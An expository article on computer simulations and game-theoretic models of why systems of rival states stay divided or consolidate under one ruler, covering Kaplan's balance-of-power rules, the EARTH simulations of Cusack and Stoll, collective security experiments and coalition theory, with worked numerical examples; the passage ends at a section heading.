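# Simulations and formal models of how state systems persist or consolidate

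## What the models ask and how they work

A state system is a set of independent states that deal with one another and have no authority above them. Political scientists call this lack of a common government anarchy, which does not imply disorder. Some state systems have remained divided among several states for centuries despite wars among their members, while others came under a single ruler. For more than half a century, researchers have built artificial state systems, mostly on computers, to find out why the outcomes differ.

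The sociologist Charles Tilly counted about 500 independent political units in Europe at the start of the early modern period and about twenty by the later twentieth century (cited in Cederman 2001, *Modeling the Self-Organized Criticality of War Size*).

*Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (Hui 2004) compares the Chinese states of 656 to 221 BC with the European states of 1495 to 1815. Both sets of states raised armies, marked borders and formed alliances against whoever looked strongest, but Europe stayed divided while the Chinese state of Qin conquered all its rivals. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth 2007) collects eight studies of premodern and non-European systems and also finds that one power repeatedly came to dominate. Eight chosen cases can't show how common each outcome is, but they are enough to reject the assumption that systems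 of rival states naturally stay divided.

### Balance, polarity and empire

The best-known explanation for why many states survive alongside each other is the balance of power, in which states check any rival that grows too strong, so that none conquers the rest. They can do this by allying or by building up their own strength, often by copying the leader's weapons and institutions. Kaufman and colleagues count an action as balancing only if it aims at the state that might come to dominate the whole system. A state that joins the strongest power against a hated neighbor is doing the opposite, called bandwagoning. Balancing is difficult because stopping a would-be conqueror benefits every state, including those that contribute nothing, so each has a reason to leave the fighting to others.

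Polarity is the number of great powers in a system. A system with one is unipolar, with two bipolar, and with more than two multipolar. Other states are not counted, so a system of a hundred states with two great powers is still bipolar. Consolidation is the fall in the number of independent states as some absorb others. Its extreme is universal empire, in which one actor controls the whole system. Hegemony is a looser term for dominance by one actor, whether or not the others formally survive.

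A balance of power among large states can hold while small ones disappear. In the late eighteenth century, Prussia, Austria and Russia kept their relative positions by dividing Poland among themselves. Europe could therefore lose most of its states without becoming a universal empire. Historical empires were never strictly universal. Rome had the Parthians on one side and unconquered tribes on others, and Kaufman and colleagues count domination of most of a system as enough. In a simulation with a closed map, one state can conquer everything, so modelers can test persistence by checking whether more than one state exists when the program stops.

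### How a simulated state system is built

Most of these artificial worlds are agent-based models, programs in which many actors follow simple rules and the overall pattern arises from their interaction. *From Agents to Outcomes* (Pepinsky 2005), a review of such work on international politics, lists what the researcher has to specify: an environment, the agents, the rules they follow with their parameters, and the passage of time. A parameter is a number, such as the chance of winning a war, that the modeler sets before a run, which is one complete execution of the program.

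In Pepinsky's toy example, squares cover a flat surface, and each square is a state. A state compares resources to choose a neighbor, then attacks it and wins with a probability of 0.5. The winner takes the loser's square, and the process repeats. No rule specifies an empire, so if one appears, it is an emergent property of the whole. Pepinsky compares this to an engineer's simulation of air striking a wing. Above a certain speed the wing rises, although the engineer wrote no rule for lift.

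The conquest models of Bremer, Mihalka, Cusack and Stoll were early relatives of this toy, and published models since then have added a good deal to it. A fairly compact one comes from Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman (2011), in *Fortune Favours the Bold*, who wanted to know whether states that overrate their own strength do worse than realistic ones. Their map is a grid of 30 by 30 provinces. Fifty states share it, each with a capital and with ten units of resources per province to begin with. In every time step all the states go through the same five phases together:

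1. Each state collects one unit of resources from every province it holds.
2. It estimates its chance of beating each neighbor and attacks the one it is likeliest to beat, provided that chance exceeds a threshold (normally one half).
3. It divides its resources among all the wars it is in, in proportion to the size of its opponents.
4. The program settles each war by a random draw. The attacker's odds depend on its share of the resources committed to that fight: half the resources give an even chance, and a parameter for decisiveness sets how steeply the odds change on either side of that point.
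5. The winner takes one adjacent province from the loser. Provinces that lose their capital, or that the conquest cuts off from it, become independent states.

The third phase can change which side is likely to win. Suppose a state with 120 units borders two states with 80 units each. If one of them attacks alone, it supplies 80 of the 200 units in the fight, or 40 percent, and will probably lose. If both attack in the same step, the defender has to split its force into two groups of 60, and each attacker supplies 80 of the 140 units in its fight, or 57 percent. Johnson and colleagues repeatedly observed such unplanned offensive alliances. They point out that defensive alliances could not arise this way because they require states to coordinate and keep promises.

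A run stopped when one state was left or when 50 steps had passed without fighting. The researchers repeated the simulation 200 times because one lucky early victory can decide a single run. In most runs, one state was left. Cederman showed the role of luck more clearly by taking a simulated world that had reached 66 states and restarting it from the identical map, 30 times at each of three settings, with new random numbers each time. The final maps differed widely. The findings a modeler can report are therefore how often each kind of ending occurs under given settings and how that frequency changes when one parameter changes.

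### Proofs, histories and simulations

Game theory addresses the same question by deduction. The theorist specifies the players, their options and their payoffs, then looks for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. A theorem about such equilibria holds for every case that meets its assumptions, whereas a simulation covers only the parameter values that somebody ran. However, the game-theoretic models have to be simpler. Pepinsky notes that simulations can handle repeated dealings among many actors that are often too complicated for equilibrium analysis, though he also reports the game theorist Ken Binmore's view that the two approaches are essentially the same enterprise.

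A historical case study has the opposite strengths, and Hui's can show how Qin defeated its rivals. Between 656 and 357 BC, by her count, Qin started 11 of the 161 wars that involved great powers. From 356 BC it introduced universal conscription, taxed nearly everything above subsistence and built an administration that reached individual households. It then started 51 of the next 95 such wars and won 47 of them. Its victims responded jointly only eight times, and they attacked one another in 27 of the 95 wars. An alliance defeated Qin in 247 BC, but Qin then bribed officials at the court of Wei to spread a rumor that the alliance's commander wanted the throne. The king dismissed him and the alliance dissolved.

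A model built on a grid of provinces includes nothing like that rumor, but it can be rerun. A modeler can remove one rule, keep the rest and run the simulation again, although the modeler also designed the simulated world. China's unification happened only once, so nobody can test whether Qin would still have won without the reforms or with a less suspicious king.

### Why the number of states tends to fall

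If every war eliminates one state, a system of ten states has a single ruler after nine wars, no matter who fights whom. The odds in each war affect only which state is left. If the odds are always even and opponents are drawn at random, each state has a one in ten chance of being the last. If one state instead has a 0.9 probability of winning any war it fights, and must fight the other nine in turn, it survives with a probability of 0.9 to the ninth power, or about 39 percent. The other 61 percent of the time, a different state is the last one left, also after nine wars.

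If a system begins with N states, conquest eliminates C of them, and B new ones form, then N − C + B remain. When B is zero, the number of states can only fall or stay the same. To keep more than one state, the system needs either conquest to stop before C reaches N − 1 or new states to form.

A model in which wars eliminate states eventually ends under one ruler, even if conquest is rare, unless the chance of elimination falls to zero or new states make up the losses. Suppose the ten states face a 1 percent chance each year that a war eliminates one of them. On average, it takes 900 years to get down to one. After 500 years, about 93 percent of runs would still have more than one state, and a researcher who stopped there would report that the system nearly always persists. After 2,000 years, only about one run in 500 would still have more than one.

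Cederman's richer model has the same ratchet, because its states cannot secede. His sample run began with 900 one-province states, and 66 were left at step 500. He then let a military innovation spread that made states more ready to attack and more likely to win, and by step 10,000 six were left. He writes that the opening phase needed precise tuning to produce a system with many states at all.

In Johnson and colleagues' model, new states can form only when a capital falls or an army cuts off a piece of territory. Most runs still ended with one state, presumably because these fragments start out small and sit next to the power that has just won. Real state systems can also gain members from outside, which a closed grid rules out. Kaufman and colleagues cite the historian Ludwig Dehio's argument that Russia and the United States, entering from the edges, repeatedly saved the European balance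 of power.

### Three brakes on conquest

Later modelers have slowed or stopped the ratchet in three main ways: attack that does not pay, costs that rise with size, and break-up.

The simplest way for many states to survive is for attack to be unattractive. In Cederman's model, a state attacks without provocation only when it has roughly 2.2 times its neighbor's resources on their shared front. Once no border has a gap that wide, fighting dies down and many states survive. Balancing alliances also deter attack, by raising the force an attacker must expect to meet. Cederman calls the resulting fragile peace meta-stable, because each decision to attack is partly random and a small change in the threshold can end the peace. In his sample run, wars broke out after an innovation lowered the threshold by 10 percent, to about two.

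How much caution limits conquest also depends on what states believe about their own strength. Johnson and colleagues found that overconfident states came to predominate, and that moderately overconfident ones did best. Many overconfident states overreached and died, but cautious states passed up wars they could have won and lost ground to neighbors that fought. In such a model, conquest removes the caution that had limited it.

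Burdens that grow with a state's size hinder a conqueror directly. The most common is loss of strength with distance, the decline in the force or revenue a state can use farther from its center. In Cederman's model, a capital collects nearly full revenue from its own province, but the rate drops quickly with distance and levels off at about 20 percent. Five remote provinces therefore yield about as much revenue as one at the center, and a sprawling state may have more borders to guard. Because remote provinces still add revenue, the revenue rule by itself slows expansion without capping it. Hui adds that a determined state can reduce these burdens. Qin, for example, took nearby land piece by piece and used each gain as a forward base for the next campaign.

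When states can break up, new ones can replace those lost to conquest. *Cycling in the Complexity of Early Societies* (Gavrilets, Anderson and Turchin, 2010) models polities that grow by conquest and shrink by secession. Chiefdoms, states and empires form, last a while and collapse over decades to centuries, and fighting can continue indefinitely. If conquest removes two states in a century and secession creates two, the number of states stays the same even though some of the states are different. A universal empire also need not be the final outcome, since its ruler has nobody left to conquer and any successful secession creates a second state. A run that ends during such an empire would therefore overstate consolidation, just as a run without secession overstates persistence if it ends too early.

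## The first conquest simulations, 1957 to 1990

The computer models grew out of a set of written rules. In *System and Process in International Politics* (1957), the political scientist Morton Kaplan set out how great powers, which he called essential actors, would have to behave for a balance of power to last. In short form, his six rules are:

1. Try to increase your capabilities, but negotiate rather than fight.
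2. Fight rather than miss a chance to increase them.
3. Stop fighting rather than eliminate another essential actor.
4. Oppose any state or coalition that is becoming predominant.
5. Restrain actors who want to put a supranational authority over the states.
6. Accept defeated essential actors back as partners, or help a lesser state grow into the role.

Kaplan thought a balance-of-power system needed at least five essential actors. Alliances have to re-form against whichever actor is ahead, and if there are only three actors and one disappears, the weaker survivor has no one left to ally with.

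A conqueror could follow the rules about gaining capabilities. The rules that protect the system require actors to spare defeated great powers and oppose a leading power. But if every great power stops before eliminating another, the number of great powers can't fall, so the system's persistence is built into the rules. A simulation in which every actor obeyed all six rules would therefore provide little evidence about persistence. The informative trials let some actors pursue power without instructing them to spare their rivals.

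Kaplan's model predicted types of alignment, not which particular states would ally, and it held only for stated values of its variables, as Kaplan (1961) explained in *Problems of Theory Building and Theory Confirmation in International Politics*. Adding personalities, inventions or domestic politics would bring it closer to history but make it less general. He compared it with the theory of the firm in economics, which can serve as a prediction (firms raise output until marginal cost equals price) or as advice on how to maximize profit. His six rules can also be read as either prediction or advice. In a competitive economy, though, firms that ignore the advice tend to disappear, so the prediction comes true among those that remain. Selection among states may work in the opposite direction, because a great power that ignores the rule about sparing its rivals gets larger.

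Kaplan pointed out that economists have another advantage. If one competitive market turns into an oligopoly, they can study another. Students of world politics have far fewer systems to study, which is one reason to build artificial ones.

Kaplan, Burns and Quandt (1960), in *Theoretical Analysis of the "Balance of Power"*, acknowledged that a theorist often has difficulty showing everything a model implies. A computer can work through the implications one move at a time. Donald Reinken described such a project in a 1968 chapter, *Computer Explorations of the "Balance of Power"*.

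Programming Kaplan's system means replacing his words with numbers, and the choice of number can matter a great deal. Suppose five powers hold 30, 20, 20, 15 and 15 percent of all capabilities. If "predominant" means anything above 30 percent, the others act as soon as the leader begins to grow. At that point, almost any two of them can outweigh it. If the threshold is half, the leader can first absorb one of the smallest powers and reach 45 percent. The remaining three then hold 55 percent, so they can stop the leader only if all three take part.

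### From human players to hexagons

Before turning to conquest models, Stuart Bremer worked on the Inter-Nation Simulation, a game in which people made decisions for imaginary nations and a set of formulas worked out the consequences. His doctoral thesis, *National and International Systems* (1970), extended the game and replaced the human decision makers with computer routines. Researchers no longer had to recruit players, so they could repeat an experiment as often as their computer budget allowed.

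In 1977 Bremer and Michael Mihalka published *Machiavelli in Machina*, subtitled "Politics among Hexagons". Its map consists of hexagons, which always share a side when they touch, so the designer doesn't have to decide, as with a square grid, whether cells that meet only at a corner count as neighbors. A victorious attacker takes over the whole of its neighbor, as in the toy example from Pepinsky. Cederman's later model transfers only part of the loser's territory, so a beaten state can often fight again.

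Richard Stoll took up the question of balancing in *System and State in International Politics* (1987). In the same year, Cusack's *Exploring Alternative Realpolitik Theses* outlined the project of that name, abbreviated EARTH. Realpolitik here means the view that states pursue power and security and that morality or law does little to restrain them. Cusack and Stoll's book *Exploring Realpolitik* (1990), the fullest version of the work, argued that much of the disagreement over this view came from the vagueness of its main concepts. Scholars can debate whether states "balance" without defining the term, but to simulate balancing they have to specify which states join which others, and when.

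### One cycle of EARTH

EARTH begins with 98 states, each a single hexagon, on a map of 7 rows of 14. In each cycle, the program selects an initiator, which may threaten a weaker neighbor. The target then seeks allies, the initiator does the same, and the target tries again. The initiator compares the two sides and either goes to war or retreats. After a war, the losers pay reparations and give up territory. The states then grow, and a researcher can also switch on civil wars within them.

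In a hypothetical dispute among five states, A has 60 units of power and threatens B, which has 40. C has 30, D has 15 and E has 10.

| Stage | A's side | B's side |
|---|---|---|
| A threatens B | 60 | 40 |
| C joins B | 60 | 70 |
| D joins A | 75 | 70 |
| E joins B | 75 | 80 |

A's side now has 75 against 80, so A backs down. The advantage switched sides with each new ally, and the smallest of the five states decided the outcome. B narrowly escaped war, since A would have fought if it had overestimated its own side by 7 percent.

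If E stays out, A's side has 75 against 70 and attacks. For illustration, we can ignore territory and assume that every participant loses a tenth of its power in the fighting, and that the losers then hand over a fifth of what they have left, which the winners divide according to size. If A's side wins, A rises from 60 to about 64 and B falls from 40 to about 29. If A then threatens B again and E joins B this time, A's side has about 80 against 60, so the coalition that would have deterred A before the war is now too weak to do so.

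In this example, A gains its advantage mainly through reparations. Without them, A's side would be weaker in the second dispute, 67.5 against 73, and A would have to back down despite having won the war. Any reparation rate above about 4.4 percent reverses that. Unequal growth could also shift the balance without a war. If A had retreated in the original dispute and then grown by 1 percent per cycle while the others stood still, its side would have been stronger after nine cycles.

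The civil war option could work in the other direction if a civil war splits a state, since that adds a member to the system. If it only drains the state's power, it slows a conqueror but also weakens a state that might have helped to stop one.

### Four foreign policies

States in EARTH can follow four policies. A primitive power seeker pursues any gain it thinks it can win. A power balancer supports the weaker side. A rational state compares what it is likely to gain from a war with what it is likely to lose. A collective security state never attacks and always helps the victim of an attack.

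If C, D and E in the table's dispute were all power balancers and took their turns in that order, C would join B because B is weaker. B's side would then be ahead by 70 to 60, so D would help A, the aggressor. Kaufman and colleagues would not call that balancing if A were the state threatening to dominate the system, but a rule based only on the size of the two sides doesn't account for that threat.

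If the same three states followed collective security, all would join B, and A, with a strength of 60, would face a combined strength of 95. A could overrate its own strength by half and still see that it would lose. *The management of power in a warring state system* compared balancing, collective security and laissez-faire policies in a large computer simulation and found that collective security tended to do better at preserving both the system and its members. A's ability to foresee defeat despite such errors may be part of the reason.

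### Whether balancing is automatic

Many realists thought a balance would form without any state adopting a policy of balancing. Kenneth Waltz gave the best-known statement of this view in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He argued that states want to survive and no higher authority will protect them, so balances tend to form even if some or all states aim at universal domination. Cusack and Stoll gave a central chapter of their book to what they called the automatic stabilization model. If these realists are right, an EARTH map full of primitive power seekers should stay divided.

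There is a decent argument that self-interest alone can lead states to restrain the strongest one. In a simple example, A has 60 units of power, B has 40, and C has 30 and cares only about its own gain. A and B are in a dispute, and C can join either. The larger side always wins, fighting itself destroys no power, and the winners take a fifth of the losers' power and share it according to size. If C joins A, it gets a third of the 8 units they take from B, or about 2.7. If it joins B, it gets three sevenths of the 12 units they take from A, or about 5.1. C therefore joins the weaker side because it gains more, and A loses power although no state set out to restrain it.

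However, the argument works only for states big enough to change the result. D has 15 units, and A leads B by 20. If D joined B first, the two would still lose, so D does better by following A. The order of moves also matters, because once D has joined A, their side has 75 units and C can bring B's side only to 70. C and E together could still make B's side the stronger one, but C would have to trust E to follow, and a state that is unsure of this may prefer to share the spoils of B's defeat.

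Chance makes the weaker side less attractive as well. Suppose the odds of victory follow the square of each side's strength and that C loses a fifth of its power, or 6 units, if its side is beaten. With C's help, A wins about 84 percent of the time, whereas B with C's help wins about 58 percent. C's expected gain is now about 1.2 units if it joins A and 0.4 if it joins B. The same greedy state that balanced when the larger side was certain to win now bandwagons, with no change in its motives. Waltz's premises about anarchy and survival don't settle which of these worlds states are in. (From 1986 onward, game theorists proved more general results about when coalitions protect their members.)

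### How rare stable multipolar systems were

A common summary of the experiments by Bremer and Mihalka and by Cusack and Stoll is that stable multipolar outcomes were rare. This casts some doubt on the belief in automatic balancing. The modelers had built these worlds on realist assumptions, with states as the only actors, no authority above them, and disputes decided by power. If those assumptions were enough to preserve several great powers, stable multipolar outcomes should have been common.

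The summary can't hold for every setting. If all 98 states follow collective security, nobody ever starts a dispute, and all 98 survive unless a civil war breaks one up. The summary is most plausible when states seek power, reparations and land make up for what the victor loses in war, and no new states form to replace those eliminated by war. The result matters because these conditions are close to the realist picture of the world, but a modeler can change any of them.

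Multipolarity was rare, but some of the other runs may have ended with two great powers rather than a universal empire, and Waltz regarded bipolar systems as more stable than multipolar ones. *Realpolitik and the Bases of Multistate System Endurance* (Cusack and Zimmer 1989) studies the endurance of the system, which can survive even when a member is destroyed, as the European system did when Poland was partitioned.

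*Cycling in the Complexity of Early Societies* lists the 1977 and 1990 models among earlier work on large polities and notes that most of that work relied on few simulation runs. Small samples also leave a lot of room for error. If 26 percent of systems in a model persist in the long term, ten runs would still all end in universal empire about one time in twenty. Ten out of ten is good evidence that persistence isn't the norm under those settings, but it doesn't rule out occasional persistence.

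Pepinsky's more basic objection is that data from a simulation necessarily reflect the theory behind it, so they can't test whether that theory is true of the real world. This is right, and it limits how far the hexagon models can count against realism as an account of history. But the models can still test whether realism's conclusion follows from its premises. If simulated states pursue power under anarchy and one of them conquers the rest, then anarchy and the pursuit of power aren't sufficient for a balance, regardless of what happened in Europe.

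The harder problem is that some of the program's assumptions don't come from realism. EARTH, for instance, handles disputes one at a time, and Gavan Duffy later replicated the model to see what happens when they run concurrently. Pepinsky complains that modelers have rarely checked whether the edges of a flat map affect their results, and that many let states fight only their neighbors. Conflict researchers had found that wars against an ally's enemy are more common than wars between adjacent states.

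A rule confining disputes to neighbors could make conquest much easier. If every hexagon on EARTH's map has the same power, a state that expands evenly from the middle is surrounded by 12 hexagons when it holds 7, and their owners can stop it if they unite. When it holds 19, only 18 surround it. If those 18 are still separate one-hexagon states and nobody farther away may help them, the conqueror is stronger than any coalition that can form against it, with only 19 percent of the map. If states could join the coalition from anywhere, the conqueror would need more than half the map.

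## Whether states that defend others preserve the system, 1989 to 1994

Under collective security, states promise to defend other countries, even those in which they have no stake. The League of Nations adopted the idea in 1920. Realists objected that a state that kept this promise would weaken itself fighting other states' wars while more selfish states conserved their strength. With EARTH, a modeler could put both kinds of state on one map and compare how many of each survived.

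In *The management of power in a warring state system*, Thomas Cusack treated the dispute as one between Realist and Idealist advice on how to manage power. He found that Idealist advice did better at preserving both the system and its member states. These are separate tests, because a system can persist while losing most of its members, for example by shrinking from 98 states to two.

Comparing policies doesn't reveal how many states have to follow one before it helps. Cusack and Stoll took this up in *Collective Security and State Survival in the Interstate System* (1994). They ran EARTH 3,240 times, for up to 1,000 cycles each, with only rational and collective-security states on the map. They tried ten mixes of the two types and varied five other parameters:

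- the cost of war to those who fight it
- whether states grow at the same rate or at different rates
- how badly states misjudge one another's power
- the reparations that losers pay
- how unequal the states are at the start

Just over 40 percent of the runs still had more than one state at the end. With this many runs, chance should move the overall figure by less than two percentage points. If each mix got an equal share of 324 runs, the margin for a single mix is about five points. Most of the earlier conquest models were run only a handful of times, so these estimates are much more precise.

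This high rate of persistence is compatible with the rarity of stable multipolar outcomes in the earlier experiments, because a system with one great power and thirty weak neighbors also counts as persisting. The 1994 runs also left out the primitive power seekers. Rational states are more cautious, and in the study's statistical model a system of them has a 0.398 chance of persisting even without collective-security states.

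### How many defenders it takes

With 75 collective-security states among the 98, the predicted chance that the system will last rises to 0.634. But a small number of collective-security states slightly lowered that chance.

A simple calculation may show how a few defenders could do harm. Suppose A has 60 units of power and every other state has 20. As in the earlier examples, each state that fights loses a tenth of its power, and the losers then hand over a fifth of what they have left. Territory doesn't matter. The larger side always wins, and equal sides have even odds. A threatens B, and some number of collective-security states come to B's aid.

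| States helping B | Combined strength against A | A's average power after a war |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 57.6 |
| 1 | 40 | 61.2 |
| 2 | 60 | 54.0 |
| 3 | 80 | 43.2 |

If no other state defends B, a rational A does not attack, because it would lose more in the fighting than B could pay in reparations. A single defender makes the war worthwhile for A, because the defender is too weak to save B but adds its own reparations to A's winnings. With two defenders the war is not worth the risk to A, and with three A is certain to lose.

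In EARTH the winner also takes territory, so A might well attack B even if B had no defender. The lone defender would still make the victory more profitable and leave A stronger for its next war. The dip in the 1994 results was small, and I would be wrong to rely on it if it came from a single mix, where random variation of five points is normal.

 

If the dip is real, it makes the policy harder to spread, because the first states to adopt it would make the system slightly less safe, and the benefit would come only after many others had joined.

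The rise at large numbers has two possible causes, and the experiment doesn't separate them. Each state that switches to collective security adds a defender and removes a possible aggressor, so a world made up entirely of such states is peaceful by definition. With 75 of them, only 23 states can start a war. If EARTH picks initiators at random, that world has about as many threats in its first 1,000 cycles as a world of 98 rational states has in 235. Some of its systems may have lasted only because the run stopped before the aggressors had enough turns.

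Replacing the 75 defenders with 75 states that never attack and never help anyone would show whether defending others contributed to persistence. If persistence still rose to about 0.63, the defending would have contributed nothing. The dip in persistence when defenders were few gives some reason to expect a different result, since removing aggressors should help from the first state onward. Helping itself therefore seems to have had some effect, at least when there were few helpers.

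### Costly wars and uneven growth

Costly war made persistence more likely, while heavy reparations made it less likely. Both effects follow from the arithmetic of a rational attack. Let A be the attacker's power and L the combined power of the losing side. If fighting costs each participant a share c of its power, and the losers then pay a share r of what they have left, a lone attacker that is sure to win makes a profit when

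r(1 − c)L > cA.

When the cost of war (c) is 0.1 and reparations (r) are 0.2, an attacker can be sure of a profitable victory only if the losing side has at least 56 percent of the attacker's power but less than 100 percent. Below 56 percent there is too little to take, and at 100 percent or more the attacker isn't sure to win. If the cost of war doubles to 0.2, the minimum rises to 125 percent, so no sure victory is profitable. If reparations then rise to 0.3, the minimum falls to 83 percent, and some sure victories are profitable again.

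In EARTH, however, territory is an additional prize and states make mistakes, so a high cost of war reduced conquest without ending it.

The system was less likely to persist when states misjudged power. Underestimates prevent some wars that the attacker would have gained from, but in a stable balance they don't offset overestimates. A deterred state that underestimates itself stays at peace, as it would have anyway, while one large overestimate can lead it to attack. Suppose a coalition is 10 percent stronger than state A, and A's estimates have a standard deviation of 10 percent. In each dispute, A has about a 16 percent chance of believing that it is the stronger side. If it attacks whenever it believes this, there is an 82 percent chance that it will attack at least once in ten such disputes.

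Uneven growth also hurt the system's chances of survival, because even tiny differences compound over 1,000 cycles. A state that grows 0.1 percent faster per cycle than its neighbors, from the same starting size, ends up 2.7 times as large as each of them. With an advantage of 0.5 percent, it ends up about 146 times as large. No alliance that balanced such a state at the start could contain it at the end, so states have to keep forming new coalitions while the number of possible partners falls.

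### A worked example

Cusack and Stoll estimated these effects with a probit regression, a standard method for outcomes that either happen or don't. It multiplies each parameter by a coefficient, adds the results into an index, and uses the bell curve to convert the index into a probability. An index of 0 means a 50 percent chance, 1 means about 84 percent, and −1 means about 16 percent.

With no collective-security states and the other parameters at their middle values, the printed coefficients give an index of about −0.20, or a 0.42 chance that the system lasts. (The paper's own figure is 0.398, and rounding in the printed coefficients explains the gap.) The starting point includes a war cost of 0.1. From there, two changes have large effects:

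| Setting | Index | Chance of persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Middle values | −0.20 | 0.42 |
| War cost doubled to 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| Growth rates vary | −0.77 | 0.22 |
| Both changes | −0.24 | 0.41 |

Costlier war and uneven growth nearly cancel each other out. Going from no collective-security states to 75 moves the index by about 0.60, only slightly more than doubling the cost of war does. Yet persuading three quarters of the world's governments to defend other states is presumably much harder than any change to a single parameter. If growth rates vary, even 75 collective-security states restore the chance of persistence to only about 0.41.

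A parameter's effect in percentage points depends on how likely the system already was to last. Doubling the cost of war shifts the index by 0.53, which adds about 21 points to the chance of lasting in the middle case but would add fewer than seven in a world where that chance was already 90 percent. The method also assumes that each parameter shifts the index by the same amount whatever the values of the others. The attack formula gives a reason to doubt this, since the reparations needed to make a war profitable depend on what the war costs.

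### Whether the defenders themselves survive

Cusack and Stoll looked at individual states in a sample of the runs to check whether a policy that was good for the system could still ruin the states that followed it. In the sample, 36 percent of collective-security states survived, compared with 28 percent of rational states. In the runs where the system lasted, the figures were 80 and 60 percent.

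A lasting system that started with 49 states of each type and lost them at these rates would keep about 69 of its 98 states, while a run that ends in universal empire keeps one. Runs of EARTH therefore typically ended with either many states or a single ruler, and a slow decline to a handful of great powers seems to have been less common. This fits the idea that a conqueror past a certain size is hard to stop.

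Nearly all survivors were in systems that lasted. If 80 percent of collective-security states in lasting systems survived, and 36 percent survived overall, then about 45 percent of collective-security states must have been in lasting systems. The same calculation for rational states gives about 47 percent. The two types were about equally likely to be in lasting systems, so the difference in their overall survival rates arose within those systems.

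That is weaker evidence against the realist objection than it looks, because pooling states from different systems can produce a difference in survival that exists in none of them. Suppose one lasting system begins with 75 collective-security states and 23 rational ones and keeps 90 percent of each. Another begins with the numbers reversed and keeps half of each. Within each system, the two types are equally safe. When the systems are pooled, however, 81 percent of collective-security states survive and only 59 percent of rational ones, because most of the collective-security states were in the safer system. Cusack and Stoll found almost exactly these percentages.

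The pooled figures therefore can't show whether a government would be safer if it adopted the policy, though a comparison within the same run could. The pooled figures do count against the strong version of the objection, in which states that fight for others die off while selfish ones survive. If that were the usual pattern, the defenders would be 20 points ahead only in a very lopsided set of runs.

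### Signs that change

Some of the parameter effects are less certain than they may appear in the table above. The coefficients on reparations and initial inequality change sign between the 1994 study's two regressions.

A reversal like this isn't necessarily a mistake, because whether a parameter helps can depend on whether one measures the survival of the system or of its members. A parameter can make universal empire more likely and still leave more states alive on average. If half of all runs last, with 20 states each, and the rest end with one, the average is 10.5 survivors. If only 40 percent last, but with 40 states each, the average rises to 16.6.

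There is a clear argument that heavier reparations should encourage conquest, but the effect of initial inequality is harder to predict. An unequal start gives some state a lead, but it may also create a second strong state that can block the first, and very weak neighbors may not be worth attacking. Since we have no firm expectation in either direction and the effect changes sign, we can't conclude much about initial inequality from EARTH. The effects of war costs and uneven growth are more credible.

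The 1994 runs also left civil war switched off, which removed one way for defeat to have lasting consequences. Stoll later ran EARTH with it on. In *Civil Reality?*, Stoll (2005) found that a state's experience of civil war can affect its experience of interstate war. In *Civil Engineering*, Stoll (2011) found that losing territory in an interstate war also affects a state's chances of civil war, although the features of a realist world weren't the main factors. A victim that collective security fails to save could thus face civil war after the invasion. That would make a failed defense more damaging than the 1994 figures imply, unless the civil war also produced new states.

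### Many wars at once

Gavan Duffy had already posed a more basic challenge in *Concurrent Interstate Conflict Simulations* (1992). His version of EARTH allowed simultaneous wars, and its results overturned some that Cusack and Stoll had obtained from the serial program.

A simple example shows how the order of events could matter this much, particularly for collective security. Suppose two aggressors have 60 units of power each, their two victims have 20 each, and three collective-security states have 20 each. If the threats come one at a time, all three defenders join the first victim. The aggressor faces 80 and backs down, and the defenders are free to do the same for the second victim. If the states, their policies and their power stay the same but both threats come at once, the defenders have to divide. Two of them can bring one victim's side up to 60, an even match, but the other victim's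 side has only 40 against 60 and loses.

Simultaneous wars can also hurt a conqueror, who may have to defend several borders while attacking across another. So there is no general reason to expect that such wars always favor consolidation.

The number of wars per cycle also changes what the parameters mean. If only one pair of states quarrels per cycle and the program picks both at random, each of 98 states is an initiator or a target once in 49 cycles on average. A state that loses a tenth of its power and grows by 1 percent per cycle recovers in 11 cycles, which is usually before its next dispute, unless it also has to fight as an ally. With many wars per cycle, it may have to fight again in the next cycle, so the same war cost of 0.1 is a much heavier burden.

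Cusack and Stoll replied that the two programs differ too much for a direct comparison. This is a reasonable defense against the charge of error, since nobody can be sure that simultaneous wars caused the disagreement. But both programs were attempts to put the same realist ideas into code. If they disagree because of details that realism doesn't specify, then the results depend on those details as well as on realism. To find out how much the results depend on timing alone, someone would have to take one program, add a switch between serial and simultaneous disputes, and repeat the 3,240 runs with nothing else changed.

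## What game theory proved about coalitions and survival, 1986 to 2024

While Cusack and Stoll were simulating wars, game theorists were trying to prove when states in a system can protect themselves. Their basic model reduces each state to one number, its share of a fixed stock of resources, so whatever one state gains, another loses. Resources count as both wealth and fighting strength. Any coalition with more than half of the stock is certain to win, and can take everything the others have without losing any resources in the fighting. No authority enforces promises, so the winners can attack one another next. Each state must therefore consider, before joining an attack, whether it would be the second victim.

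Niou and Ordeshook (1986), in *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems*, assumed that leaders want more resources but put their country's survival first. They developed the theory with Gregory Rose in *The Balance of Power* (1989), which distinguishes two kinds of stability. A system is stable if no state risks losing its sovereignty. The distribution of resources is stable if threats and wars also can't move resources between states, so that shares change only when some economies grow faster than others. Van Belle (1998), in *Balance of Power and System Stability*, calls such a distribution frozen. All states survive in a frozen system, but they can also all survive in a system where they win and lose resources.

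### Four states with 40, 30, 25 and 5

Suppose A has 40 units, B has 30, C has 25 and D has 5. A minimal winning coalition is one that holds more than half of the total but would lose its majority if any member left. The three here are A and B with 70, A and C with 65, and B and C with 55. D belongs to none of them, because any two of the others win without D and no single one of them wins with only D's help.

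Niou, Ordeshook and Rose call a state essential if it belongs to at least one minimal winning coalition. Their main result is that in this simple world essential states can secure their survival and inessential ones can't. An essential state always has something to offer, because some coalition wins with it and loses without it. D is inessential because no coalition needs its 5 units to win. If A and B take those units and split them evenly, the shares become 42.5, 32.5 and 25, and all three remaining states are essential.

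D is doomed by how the other states' shares are divided, not by its small size. If the shares were 45, 25, 25 and 5, the two middle states would together hold exactly half the total and would need D's 5 units to defeat A, which would make D essential.

An essential state can protect itself by giving up resources. Suppose A and B threaten C in the original system. C can give 10 of its 25 units to A, which brings A to exactly 50. A has no reason to refuse, since B would never help it get past half. Afterward, every winning coalition has to include A, because the other three states hold only 50 units together. But no state will join A, because any gain would give A a majority and let it conquer its partner, and without a gain A would have no reason to fight. The distribution therefore stays at 50, 30, 15 and 5. C keeps its independence, and even D is now safe, since A and D together would have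 a majority.

If A had started with 60, it would be a winning coalition by itself, and all the others would be inessential. Together they would have 40, so no alliance or payment could save them. In this model, states have to stop a rival before it has more than half of the total.

### Why attackers can't finish off their victims

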